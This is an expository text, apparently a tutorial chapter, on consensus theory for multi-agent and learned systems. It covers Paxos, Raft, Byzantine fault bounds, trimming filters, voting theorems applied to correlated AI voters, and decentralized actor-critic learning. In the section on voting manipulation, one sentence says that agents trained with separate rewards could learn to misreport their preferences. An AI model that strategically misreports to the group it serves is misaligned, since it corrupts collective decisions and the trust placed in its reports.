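The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but the exact sequence of events that prevents agreement may be very rare. Fischer and colleagues suggest getting around the theorem by making assumptions about timing or by requiring termination only with probability 1. Michael Ben-Or published a protocol of the second kind in 1983, in which agents that see no clear preference in the group toss coins. Eventually, enough coins land the same way for the agents to agree. Fischer and colleagues also give a deterministic protocol for when a majority of agents work at the start and none crashes later.

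### Majorities and leaders

Paxos, which Leslie Lamport first described in 1990, guarantees agreement and validity however long messages are delayed, but it does not guarantee termination. It needs more than half of the servers to be working, and it assumes that servers may crash but do not send false messages. Databases use Paxos and related algorithms to keep copies of their records identical.

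An agent with a proposal picks a number higher than any it has seen and asks the servers to promise to ignore lower-numbered proposals. Each server that promises also reports the latest proposal it has accepted, if any. Once a majority has promised, the proposer sends out a value. It can send any value if none of the servers reported an accepted proposal. Otherwise it must send the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported. The value is chosen if a majority accepts it.

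Suppose five servers are using Paxos to choose a meeting point. Servers 1, 2 and 3 accept proposal 1, "north", but the proposer crashes before announcing the result. A second proposer wants "south" and gets promises from servers 3, 4 and 5 for proposal 2. Server 3 reports that it accepted "north", so the second proposer must propose "north" too. Any two majorities of the five servers share at least one server, so Paxos preserves a decision even if nobody has announced it.

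Two proposers can keep interrupting each other, each collecting promises for a higher number before the other's value is chosen. The protocol may then never decide, a possibility that Fischer and colleagues proved unavoidable. In practice, designers make one proposer the leader and replace it if it stays silent for too long. Once messages arrive promptly and a single leader remains, the protocol finishes.

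In Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, servers elect a leader by majority vote, and the leader decides the order of new log entries. An entry is final once a majority of servers has stored it during that leader's term. Servers vote only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as their own, so a new leader has every final entry. A server stands for election if it receives nothing from the leader for a randomly chosen period. The periods are random so that servers rarely stand at the same moment.

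### Agents that lie

A Byzantine agent may deviate from the rule in any way, by fault or by intent, for instance by sending different values to different agents. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, unless agents can sign their messages, tolerating f Byzantine agents requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total.

Aspnes presents a later proof for three agents, A, B and C, one of whom may be Byzantine. Imagine two copies of each agent in a ring:

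A₀ – B₀ – C₀ – A₁ – B₁ – C₁ – back to A₀

The small number is each copy's starting value. Each copy runs its usual program and treats its two neighbours as the other two members of a group of three. Any two neighbours in the ring then receive exactly the messages they could receive in a real group whose third member is Byzantine and imitates the other four copies.

B₀ and C₀ both start with 0, so by validity they must decide 0. A₁ and B₁ both start with 1, so they must decide 1. But C₀ and A₁ are also neighbours, so they must agree, and no program can meet all three requirements. If a protocol existed for a larger group of 3f agents, three agents could each simulate a third of the group, which would contradict this result.

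Random choices do not remove the limit. In any run of the ring, at least one of the three requirements fails, so at least one of them fails with probability at least 1/3. The protocol then fails with at least that probability in the corresponding group of three.

With 3f + 1 agents, agreement is possible in f + 1 rounds. The agents report what they have heard, then what others have reported hearing, and so on. They then resolve the reports by majority, starting with the last round. If some pairs of agents have no direct link, the network must also be connected well enough that cutting it in two requires removing at least 2f + 1 agents. Agents can then send each message along 2f + 1 separate routes, at most f of which contain a liar, and the recipient takes the majority version.

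Digital signatures allow agreement among fewer agents, because a Byzantine agent cannot misquote an honest one. In a protocol by Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong, every agent that forwards a value adds its signature. In the last round, agents accept a new value only if it carries f + 1 signatures. At least one of these signatures belongs to an honest agent, which has already sent the value to everyone. The protocol reaches agreement in f + 1 rounds for any number of Byzantine agents.

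Signatures prove who sent a value, but not that the value is true. Honest agents must therefore still outnumber Byzantine ones to guarantee both agreement and the validity condition that honest agents decide on a value if they all start with it. Suppose two agents start with 0 and 1, and either could be Byzantine. Each must decide on its own value in case it is the only honest agent, so they disagree if both are honest.

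### Discarding extreme values

Averaging needs a simpler defence than these protocols because the agents' values only have to get closer and closer. This goal is called approximate agreement, and *Matrix Representation of Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) credits Dolev and colleagues with introducing it for groups with Byzantine members. The usual method is a trimming filter, which discards the f largest and the f smallest values before averaging.

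Suppose each of four agents exchanges messages with the other three. Three are honest and hold the values 10, 12 and 14, and the fourth is Byzantine, so f = 1. Each honest agent lists its own value and the three it receives, discards the largest and the smallest, and averages the other two.

| What the Byzantine agent sends | Values on the list | Values kept | New value | Without trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
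| 100 | 10, 12, 14, 100 | 12, 14 | 13 | 34 |
| 0 | 0, 10, 12, 14 | 10, 12 | 11 | 9 |

The third honest agent ends up between 11 and 13 no matter what the Byzantine agent sends it. The spread of the honest values falls from 4 to 2.

This works for any false values. If the honest values are a ≤ b ≤ c, the average after trimming always lies between (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2, so the spread at least halves in every round. After ten rounds, the spread is below 0.004. A false value can remain after trimming only if it lies between two honest values, so it can no longer move any agent's average outside the honest range.

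Trimming would not bring the honest agents in the three-agent example at the start of this section to agreement. Suppose the two honest agents hold 10 and 14, and the Byzantine agent always sends 10 to the first and 14 to the second. The first sees 10, 10 and 14, and the second sees 10, 14 and 14. After dropping the highest and lowest values, the first keeps 10 and the second keeps 14, so neither ever changes its value.

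Approximate agreement also avoids the limit that Fischer and colleagues proved. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) note in Part II of *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* that when delays are unbounded, agents can reach approximate agreement despite Byzantine faults but cannot guarantee exact agreement.

The filter removes extreme values even when they are correct. For example, if one honest robot out of four has seen an obstacle and reports a very different value, the others discard the most important report.

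### Which networks are robust enough

On a network with missing links, trimming can stop agents from agreeing even if none of them is faulty. For example, suppose there are two groups of ten agents, where each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other group. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 10. With f = 1, every agent receives a single value from the other group, discards it as extreme and keeps its starting value.

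This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it requires removing ten agents. But no agent receives messages from enough agents outside its own group.

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, found the exact condition for a version of the rule in which agents always keep their own value and trim only what they receive. Remove any set of up to f agents, and divide the others into a left group, a right group and possibly a middle group. In every such division, at least one of these must hold:

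- some agent in the left group hears from at least f + 1 agents in the middle and right groups
- some agent in the right group hears from at least f + 1 agents in the middle and left groups

To see why this is necessary, suppose a division fails both tests, with everyone on the left at 0 and everyone on the right at 10. The removed agents are Byzantine and send −5 to the left and 15 to the right. An agent on the left receives at most f values below 0 and at most f above 0. It cannot tell which of them are false, so 0 is the only value certain to lie in the honest range. The agent therefore stays at 0, and the right group stays at 10 for the same reason.

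The condition implies that there are more than 3f agents and, when f > 0, that each hears from at least 2f + 1 others. *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2014) gives a corresponding exact condition for networks where the agents are honest but some links corrupt messages.

Heath LeBlanc and colleagues developed a similar measure at about the same time. They call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent has r or more neighbours outside its own group. Trimming works against f Byzantine agents if the network is (2f + 1)-robust. The network with two groups of ten is only 1-robust.

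Vaidya and colleagues' condition applies only to rules that, like averaging, compute each new value from the current value and the latest messages, and always stay within the range of the honest agents' values. Agents with more memory could reach agreement in the two groups of ten by sending each message along separate routes and accepting the version that most routes deliver.

### Values with more than one number

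When agents must agree on a position or a set of network parameters, they can trim each number separately, but the combined result may not make sense. For example, three honest agents choosing among three routes might each be certain of a different one, so they hold the probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A Byzantine agent also sends (1, 0, 0). Dropping the highest and lowest values for each entry and averaging the rest gives (0.5, 0, 0), which does not add up to one, although all four agents sent probabilities that did.

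A stricter form of validity requires the result to lie within the convex hull of the honest agents' values, as in the rendezvous problem. When each value consists of d numbers, this takes at least 3f + 1 or (d + 1)f + 1 agents, whichever is larger, even if the agents work in rounds. Without a bound on message delays, approximate agreement takes (d + 2)f + 1 agents. Nitin Vaidya and Vijay Garg, and independently Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy, published these bounds in 2013.

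The reason is geometric. Three agents start at the corners of a triangle, and any one of them may be Byzantine. The agent at corner A knows that it is honest. If B is Byzantine, the result must be on the side between A and C, and if C is Byzantine, it must be on the side between A and B. These sides meet only at A, so the agent has to stay there. The other two have to stay at their corners for the same reason, so the three never agree. In three dimensions, four agents at the corners of a tetrahedron have the same problem.

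Robots agreeing on a meeting point on a flat floor still need at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones, and drones meeting in the air need 4f + 1. Agreeing on the parameters of a neural network with a million parameters would take 1,000,002 agents to tolerate just one Byzantine agent. Training algorithms that average parameters must therefore use a weaker form of validity.

### Identical agents in a ring

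Even without faults, agents can fail to agree if they have to choose a leader from among themselves. Suppose identical agents form a ring, run the same deterministic program and start in the same state. In the first round they all send and receive the same messages, so they move to the same new state. The same happens in every later round, so if one agent ever declares itself leader, all of them do.

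This is the idea behind Angluin's result. Knowing the number of agents does not help them choose a leader, but any lasting difference between them can. On a line of three, the middle agent can become the leader because only it has two neighbours. If the agents have identity numbers, the one with the highest number can become the leader.

Agents can also elect a leader using independent random numbers. *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, describes a method in which each of the *a* agents still in the contest becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Each candidate sends a token round the ring, and every agent counts the tokens. If there is one candidate, it becomes leader. If there are several, only they enter the next phase, and if there are none, the same agents try again. The average number of phases approaches 2.44 as the ring grows.

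The agents need to know the size of the ring for this. Itai and Rodeh show that without some information about the size, no algorithm that stops can keep its probability of error below a fixed limit in rings of every size.

The random numbers must also differ between agents, because copies of a program that start from the same random seed generate the same numbers and remain identical. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) studies cases in between, where the agents' random numbers are correlated.

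### Which limits apply to trained policies

The proofs of these limits assume little about how an agent chooses its messages and actions. Fischer and colleagues allow agents with infinitely many internal states, and Halpern and Moses allow any rule that depends on an agent's history. Both definitions include neural networks of any size, regardless of training. Both also include agents that keep learning during use, because their changing weights are part of their internal state.

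The proofs depend on situations that an agent cannot tell apart however well it reasons, so a larger network or longer training does not help. A stochastic policy, which samples its actions from probabilities that the network computes, can help.

| Limit | Do independent random choices help? | Other ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| No guaranteed joint action over unreliable messages | Partly: over R rounds, the worst-case probability of disagreement is at least 1/R | A prior plan, or known loss rates |
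| No guaranteed decision if delays have no bound and one agent may crash | Yes: agents can decide with probability 1 | Bounded delays, or approximate agreement |
| f + 1 rounds for f crashes | Sometimes: certain protocols need fewer rounds on average | None in the worst case |
| 3f + 1 agents for f Byzantine ones | No: three agents still fail at least a third of the time in some situation | Signatures |
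| No leader among identical agents in a ring | Yes, if they know the ring's size | Identity numbers, or an uneven network |

Engineers often let a policy choose actions at random during training but have it always take the most probable action afterward. This makes the policy deterministic, so they can lose the benefit of randomness without noticing. The random ranking that Patil and colleagues built into their agents avoids this problem only if the agents keep drawing independent random numbers after training.

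A limit also applies only if the task matches the model behind it. Three differences are common in multi-agent reinforcement learning:

- **Agents may have other sources of information.** A robot that can see its partner start to move does not depend on messages alone.
- **Training can supply a plan.** A convention learned in joint training can do the same job as a plan that the generals agreed on before leaving camp, though not with a separately trained partner.
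- **The reward may ask for less.** Most rewards measure average success. A team that meets in 99.9% of trials does not contradict a theorem that rules out certainty.

In many simulators, all agents act in step and every message arrives on time, so the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues does not apply. It may apply when the same policies run on a real network with unpredictable delays.

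A guarantee proved for a particular rule, such as that the trimming filter halves the spread, does not carry over to a network trained to imitate that rule. A network trained on values from 0 to 20 might match the filter closely in that range but respond unpredictably when a Byzantine agent sends 1,000,000.

Engineers can keep the guarantee that agents never reach different decisions by using Paxos to choose between the networks' proposals. The guarantee holds under Paxos's assumptions however badly the networks perform, but any decision will be bad if every proposal is bad.

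Some proofs also hold when part of the algorithm is learned. With the four agents above, a neural network could set the weights on the two values that remain after trimming. As long as both weights are at least 0.1 and add up to one, the spread of the honest agents' values shrinks by at least 10% in every round, whatever the network has learned and whatever observations it uses.

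## Theorems on voting and majority rules

Suppose three robots are driving side by side towards a tree. Two want to turn 30 degrees left and one wants to turn 30 degrees right. If they average their headings, they all turn 10 degrees left and may hit the tree. They can vote instead, because they are choosing from a fixed list of options. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (Valentini, 2019) distinguishes this kind of choice from agreement on a continuous quantity.

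A vote can express a belief or a preference. If all three robots want the quickest safe route, any disagreement is about a fact, and we can ask how often the majority is right. If their owners want different routes, there may be no right answer, so the problem is to decide whose wishes count.

### When a majority beats its members

Suppose one route is better, each of three robots picks it with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With five robots this rises to 0.837, and with eleven to 0.922.

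The French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the theorem with two conditions. Whichever option is correct, each voter must have the same probability p > 1/2 of choosing it, and the votes must be independent once the correct option is fixed. The majority is then more likely to be right than one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below 1/2, the majority is less reliable than one voter. For example, three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

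The margin of the vote also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by d votes as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is the probability that a single robot is right. At p = 0.7, a 2–1 majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single robot, while a 3–0 majority is right 93% of the time. An 8–6 majority and a 2–0 majority are both right 84.5% of the time because both win by two votes.

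### Shared errors

Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this by common causes, such as shared evidence or shared ways of interpreting it. Fog, for example, may distort every robot's camera images at once. In each row below, an agent is right 70% of the time on average, and the agents' errors are independent within each type of situation.

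| How often each agent is right | Majority of three | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% in every situation | 78.4% | Approaches 100% |
| 90% in three quarters of situations, 10% in the rest | 73.6% | Approaches 75% |
| 100% in half of situations, 40% in the rest | 67.6% | Approaches 50% |

In the last row, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong whenever the situation is even slightly misleading. Each agent's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether voting will help.

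Agents that share parameters are an extreme case. A hundred copies of a deterministic policy with the same observations all vote the same way, so their votes carry no more information than one. Sampling votes at random from one network may not help much. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models. They modelled each vote as depending on a hidden score and estimated how strongly these scores were correlated. The median correlation was 1.00 between repeated samples from the same model, and the average was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

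In the simplest version of their model, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where ρ is the correlation and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For agents that are right 70% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of about 25%, compared with 30% for one agent.

Training different networks on similar data can also lead to shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they carry roughly as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. With the measured correlation of 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters, and adding similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared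 with 71.8% for the best single model and a prediction of about 94% for independent voters.

A majority vote among copies of one model can be more accurate than any single copy if the copies receive different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that used the same model but received different examples and context. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, one percentage point above the best single classifier. Majority voting might also help robots that share a policy but view a scene from different sides, though this has to be measured.

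### How many votes should be enough

For two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it does not matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: gaining votes never hurts an option, and one extra vote breaks a tie in its favour.

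Designers may have good reasons to drop one of these conditions. Suppose three robots vote on whether an obstacle blocks the path, and each is independently right 70% of the time, with or without an obstacle. Under majority rule, the group misses 21.6% of obstacles and stops on 21.6% of clear paths. If one vote is enough to stop the group, it misses only 2.7% of obstacles but stops on 65.7% of clear paths. This second rule violates neutrality, but it is sensible if a collision is far worse than a delay.

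Li and Hai tested thresholds chosen in this way. They estimated the models' error rates on half of their test items and measured the cost of mistakes on the other half. Choosing the threshold based on the costs of the two errors and the correlations cut the total cost by 16% compared with majority voting. When they ignored the correlations, about four fifths of that reduction remained.

### Three options and conflicting rewards

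Suppose robots from three companies must choose a shared charging site. Robot 1 ranks the sites A, B, C from best to worst, robot 2 ranks them B, C, A, and robot 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. If they vote on A against B first and then on the winner against C, the result is C. If they start with B against C and then vote on the winner against A, the result is A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

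Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings also have problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that no rule can meet together when there are more than two options (and at least two voters):

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a group ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
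- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Voters may also have reasons to lie. In the vote that starts with A against B, robot 1 ends up with C, its worst site. If it pretends to prefer B to A, B wins the first vote and then beats C, so robot 1 gets a site it prefers to C. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that such opportunities are hard to avoid. It covers deterministic rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots, when voters may have any ranking. If at least three options can win and no voter can dictate the result, then in some situation a voter gains by misreporting. Agents trained with separate rewards could learn to misreport without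 anyone intending it.

Both theorems have less force for a team with one shared reward. Its members can still produce the rankings in the example, because they have seen different things and estimate rewards differently. But Arrow's rules use only rankings, since Arrow saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Teammates who estimate the same reward can compare numbers. Suppose they estimate the following rewards:

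| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Robot 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Robot 3 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 7.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |

The rankings form a cycle, but the averages favour B. No robot has a selfish reason to exaggerate, because they all receive the same reward. A designer should check that the reward is shared, since agents can have a common goal but separate rewards, as the swimmers in the rendezvous experiment did.

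Restricting the possible preferences can also help when rewards differ. Suppose robots at positions 0, 3 and 12 on a road must choose a meeting point, and each wants it as close as possible to itself. If they average their reported positions, the robot at 12 can report 33 and move the meeting point from 5 to 12. If they use the median report, which is 3, no robot can bring the meeting point closer to itself by lying.

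### Copying a random neighbour

The rules so far need someone to collect the ballots. In the voter model, each agent instead repeatedly copies the current choice of a random neighbour. *Bounds on the Voter Model in Dynamic Networks* (Berenbrink, Giakkoupis and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which an agent copies with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise keeps its choice. If every agent copied in every round, three agents in a line that started with left, right and left would switch to right, left and right, then back, forever.

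With the pauses, agents in a fixed, connected network reach agreement with probability 1. An option's chance of winning is proportional to the total number of links held by the agents that start with it. In the line of three, the middle agent has two links and the end agents have one each, so "right" wins half the time even though only the middle agent starts with it.

If all agents have the same number of links, an option's chance of winning equals its initial share of the votes. When 70 out of 100 agents start with the correct option, the group settles on it 70% of the time. This happens because each choice can be traced back from agent to agent, and these trails eventually merge into one. The group ends up with the starting choice of a single random agent, so it reaches agreement without the gain in accuracy that the jury theorem promises. If one agent never changes its choice, everyone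 else eventually adopts it.

Agreement can also take a long time. For n agents, the expected number of rounds grows with n² in a ring, and with n even if every agent is linked to every other. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, give an upper limit proportional to n³ for any connected network on which the model converges.

Checking two neighbours makes a large difference. Suppose each agent checks two random neighbours and switches only if both disagree with it, which amounts to a majority vote of three, including its own. In a large, fully linked group where 70% start with the correct option, the expected share rises to about 78%, 88%, 96% and 99.5% over four rounds. Berenbrink and colleagues cite a proof that, on certain well-connected networks, this rule needs a number of rounds proportional to log n if one option starts with a large enough lead.

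Agents can also favour better options. Berenbrink and colleagues study agents that always copy the best option when they meet it but copy the others with a clearly lower probability. They prove that the best option almost certainly wins, and wins quickly on well-connected networks, if every agent has the same number of links and the number of initial supporters of the best option is at least proportional to log n. Trained agents could set these probabilities from their estimates of each option's reward, but the theorem applies only if those estimates favour the best option.

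### Following the local majority

Under the local majority rule, each agent adopts the most common choice among its neighbours and keeps its own if there is a tie. With two options and two-way links of equal weight, the agents always eventually either settle on fixed choices or alternate between two patterns. Shirzadi and colleagues report that this takes at most on the order of n² rounds for n agents, and that some networks need nearly that many.

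Agents can stop switching before they all agree. In the network with two groups of ten from the previous section, each agent has nine neighbours in its own group and one in the other. If one group starts with "left" and the other with "right", no agent ever switches.

The result can also contradict the overall majority. Suppose five agents are all linked to each other, and each also has three followers who are linked only to it. The five start with left and their 15 followers start with right. Each of the five sees four neighbors choosing left and three choosing right, so it stays with left, while every follower switches to left. After one round all 20 agents choose left, although only a quarter of them started with it. In the voter model, left would win from the same start with probability 0.7.

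*Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (Goel and Sah, 2026) proves that N agents on a random network, starting with random choices, almost certainly all agree after a fixed number of rounds if the average number of neighbours grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. The option with a small initial lead wins because its lead grows each round by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of neighbours. With a million agents and 100 neighbours each, a lead of about 1,000 becomes about 10,000, then 100,000, and soon all the agents agree.

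Having few neighbours can prevent unanimity. *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics* (2019) cites a proof that random networks in which everyone has four neighbours almost certainly never become unanimous if each option starts with between one third and two thirds of the votes.

Agents that mostly listen to those who agree with them are slow to change their opinions. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (Dumitriu, Juo and Wang, 2026) studies networks that are redrawn every round, with links more likely between agents that currently agree. If such links are three times as likely, a typical agent in the minority has mostly opposing neighbors only when the majority outnumbers the minority by more than three to one. When the majority's lead is smaller but still a fixed fraction of the group, the number of rounds needed for unanimity grows as a power of the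 number of agents, N.

### What each method needs to hear

| Method | Communication |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Everyone's vote, collected once |
| Fixed threshold | Enough matching votes to reach the threshold |
| Ranked voting | Everyone's full ranking |
| Voter model | One neighbour per round |
| Two-neighbour rule | Two neighbours per round |
| Local majority | All neighbours in every round |

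If a winner needs votes from more than half of all agents, as in Paxos, late votes cannot produce a different winner. Under the rules that use only information from neighbours, agents cannot tell when the whole network agrees, which is also true of averaging.

Agents can also count votes by averaging. Each agent starts with 1 for left or 0 for right, and the group averages these numbers with balanced weights. A result above 1/2 means left has won. This gives the true majority on any fixed, connected network, but close votes require precision. If 101 agents split 51 to 50 for left, the average is about 0.505, so each agent's estimate must be within about 0.005 of it to be sure of choosing the winning side.

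### Training agents to vote

These theorems take the voters as given, but a designer of learned agents also decides how to train them. In a large group, an agent learns little from a reward based only on the group's decision, because its vote changes that decision only when the others are tied. If the others are each independently right 70% of the time, they tie in 42% of votes among three agents, but only about once in 77,000 votes among 101. When the correct answer is known during training, rewarding each agent for voting correctly avoids this problem.

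The designer must also measure how often the trained agents are wrong together in situations like those they will face in use. On held-out test items, Li and Hai's model explained 97% of the variation in the cost of group decisions when it included correlations, and 84% when it assumed independence.

Voting theory does not determine which options agents should vote on. Two cars at a crossing, for example, need to vote on complete plans, such as "northbound first" or "eastbound first", instead of on "go" or "stop". If each car votes to go first, the result is a tie, and something other than the vote has to break it.

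## Convergence proofs for reinforcement learning with an averaging step

Suppose three robots share a narrow corridor, and each receives its own reward. If robot 1 steps aside, it loses 1 and the other two gain 3 each, so the average reward rises by 5/3. But robot 1 sees only its own reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would teach it to stay put.

A central computer could collect all the rewards and train every robot on the average, but some groups have no such computer, and in a large group it can become a bottleneck. The robots can instead estimate what is good for the whole team by averaging their estimates with their neighbours' during training. Researchers have combined a theorem about averaging with one about reinforcement learning to prove that this method converges under certain conditions.

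### From tables to shared critics

Soummya Kar, José Moura and Vincent Poor published an early version, distributed Q-learning, in 2013. Each agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how much reward will follow if the agents take joint action a in state s. After each step, an agent moves the relevant entry towards its neighbours' entries and towards a new estimate based on its own reward. Kar and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, every agent's table converges to the correct values for the agents' average reward, from which the agents can find the best joint action in each state.

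Tables quickly become too large as the number of agents grows. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table with a critic that computes Q from a few parameters. One of its simulations has 20 states and 20 agents with two actions each. A table would need about 21 million entries, while each critic has ten parameters.

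### One round of the algorithm

Let J be the long-run average of the whole team's rewards, and let θᵢ be the parameters of agent i's policy πᵢ. Zhang and colleagues prove that J rises fastest if θᵢ changes in the direction

E[Aᵢ ψᵢ],

where E stands for the average over the situations that the current policies produce. The term ψᵢ is the gradient of log πᵢ(s, aᵢ), which is the direction that makes agent i's latest action more likely. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better that action was for the team than agent i's usual behaviour, given what the others did:

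Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(s, b) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ), summed over agent i's possible actions b.

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. If robot 1 steps aside half the time, and the team's value is 5/3 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the average value is 5/6. Stepping aside therefore has an advantage of 5/3 − 5/6 = 5/6, so robot 1 should do it more often.

Agent i does not need to know the other agents' policies. The agents choose their actions independently once they have seen the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only one term contains θᵢ. But agent i still needs Q, which depends on every agent's rewards.

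Each agent therefore keeps its own critic Q(s, a; ωᵢ) with parameters ωᵢ. In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the critic is linear. It describes each combination of state and joint action by a list of numbers φ(s, a), called features, multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results. One round has five steps:

1. Agent i receives its reward rᵢ and sees the new state s′ and the next joint action a′. It also keeps a running average μᵢ of its own rewards.
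2. It computes the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between its old estimate and a newer one: δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ).
3. It corrects its critic: ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + β δᵢ φ(s, a), where β is the critic's step size.
4. It sends ω̃ᵢ to its neighbours and averages what it receives: the new ωᵢ is Σ cᵢⱼ ω̃ⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j.
5. It changes its policy: the new θᵢ is θᵢ + α Aᵢ ψᵢ, where α is the actor's step size. It computes Aᵢ with the critic it had at the start of the round.

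The error in step 2 subtracts μᵢ instead of discounting later rewards, because the goal is the long-run average.

Suppose three agents in a line receive rewards of 0, 3 and 12. Each agent's critic has one parameter, and the parameters and running averages all start at 0. The feature is 1, and β is 0.1. Each agent's error equals its own reward, so step 3 gives parameters of 0, 0.3 and 1.2. In step 4, the averaging rule with a step size of 1/3 changes these to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5, the same value a central critic would have calculated from the average reward of 5.

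This works in general because δᵢ is linear in the reward, the running average and the critic's parameters. The average of the agents' errors therefore equals the error of a central critic that sees the average reward. The agents never send their rewards or policies to each other.

In step 2, every agent has to know the next joint action before it can learn from the current one. Zhang and colleagues' second version avoids this by using a critic V(s) that depends only on the state. With this critic alone, an agent could judge its latest action only by its own reward. Averaging corrects for this in the critics, but the agents do not average their policies. Each agent therefore also learns a formula that predicts the team's average reward from the state and the joint action, and the agents average the formula's parameters too. An agent then updates its policy using the predicted team reward instead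 of its own reward.

### What the proof assumes

Some of the assumptions come from consensus theory and others from reinforcement learning.

| Assumption | Source | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The weights each agent gives add up to one, and the weights it receives add up to one on average | Consensus theory | Every agent's reward counts equally |
| The changing links connect the network on average | Consensus theory | Averaging reduces disagreement |
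| Link failures do not depend on the current rewards | Consensus theory | Bad news travels as well as good news |
| Every agent sees the whole state and all actions | Reinforcement learning | All critics evaluate the same situations |
| All critics are linear and use the same features | Reinforcement learning | The critics have a single solution to converge to |
| Every action keeps a positive probability, and every state stays reachable | Reinforcement learning | The agents keep gathering evidence about everything |
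| Both step sizes shrink over time, and the actor's shrinks faster | Reinforcement learning | The critic can keep up with the changing policies |

The proofs assume fairly little about the network. Links can fail at random, and agents can exchange parameters in random pairs, as in gossip. Agents can also choose suitable weights using only local information. One common rule gives each link the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the neighbour counts at its two ends. For the line of three, this gives the weight of 1/3 used above. As with ordinary averaging, a single agent that sends false parameters can mislead all the others.

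Both versions of the algorithm assume that every agent sees the full state and the joint action, which is much harder to arrange. The averaging step makes up for private rewards but not for limited views, so each robot in the corridor would have to know where all the others are and what they just did.

Identical features also matter for the averaging, because averaging parameters is only meaningful if each parameter has the same role in every critic. Neural networks can violate this condition even when they compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a critic that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x. Another critic might have the same two units in the opposite order and give the same output, but averaging the two critics' parameters one by one would make every parameter zero.

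### How the proof works

The proof separates the critics' parameters into their average and each agent's difference from it.

Each round of averaging reduces the disagreement between agents, but their different rewards then create more. Suppose averaging leaves a fraction ρ of the disagreement, and each learning step adds at most βD, where D reflects how different the agents' errors are. The disagreement then settles at or below βDρ/(1 − ρ). It disappears in the long run because β shrinks towards zero.

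The network affects how long this takes. For the line of three, ρ is 2/3, so the limit on the disagreement is 2βD. For a line of 100 agents with the same weights, the limit is about 3,000βD. The theorem covers both networks, but on the long line β may have to become very small before the critics are close to agreement, and a small β also makes them learn slowly.

Once the differences are negligible, the average critic behaves like a single critic trained on the team's average reward. An earlier proof in reinforcement learning theory shows that such a critic converges if it is linear and the policies are fixed.

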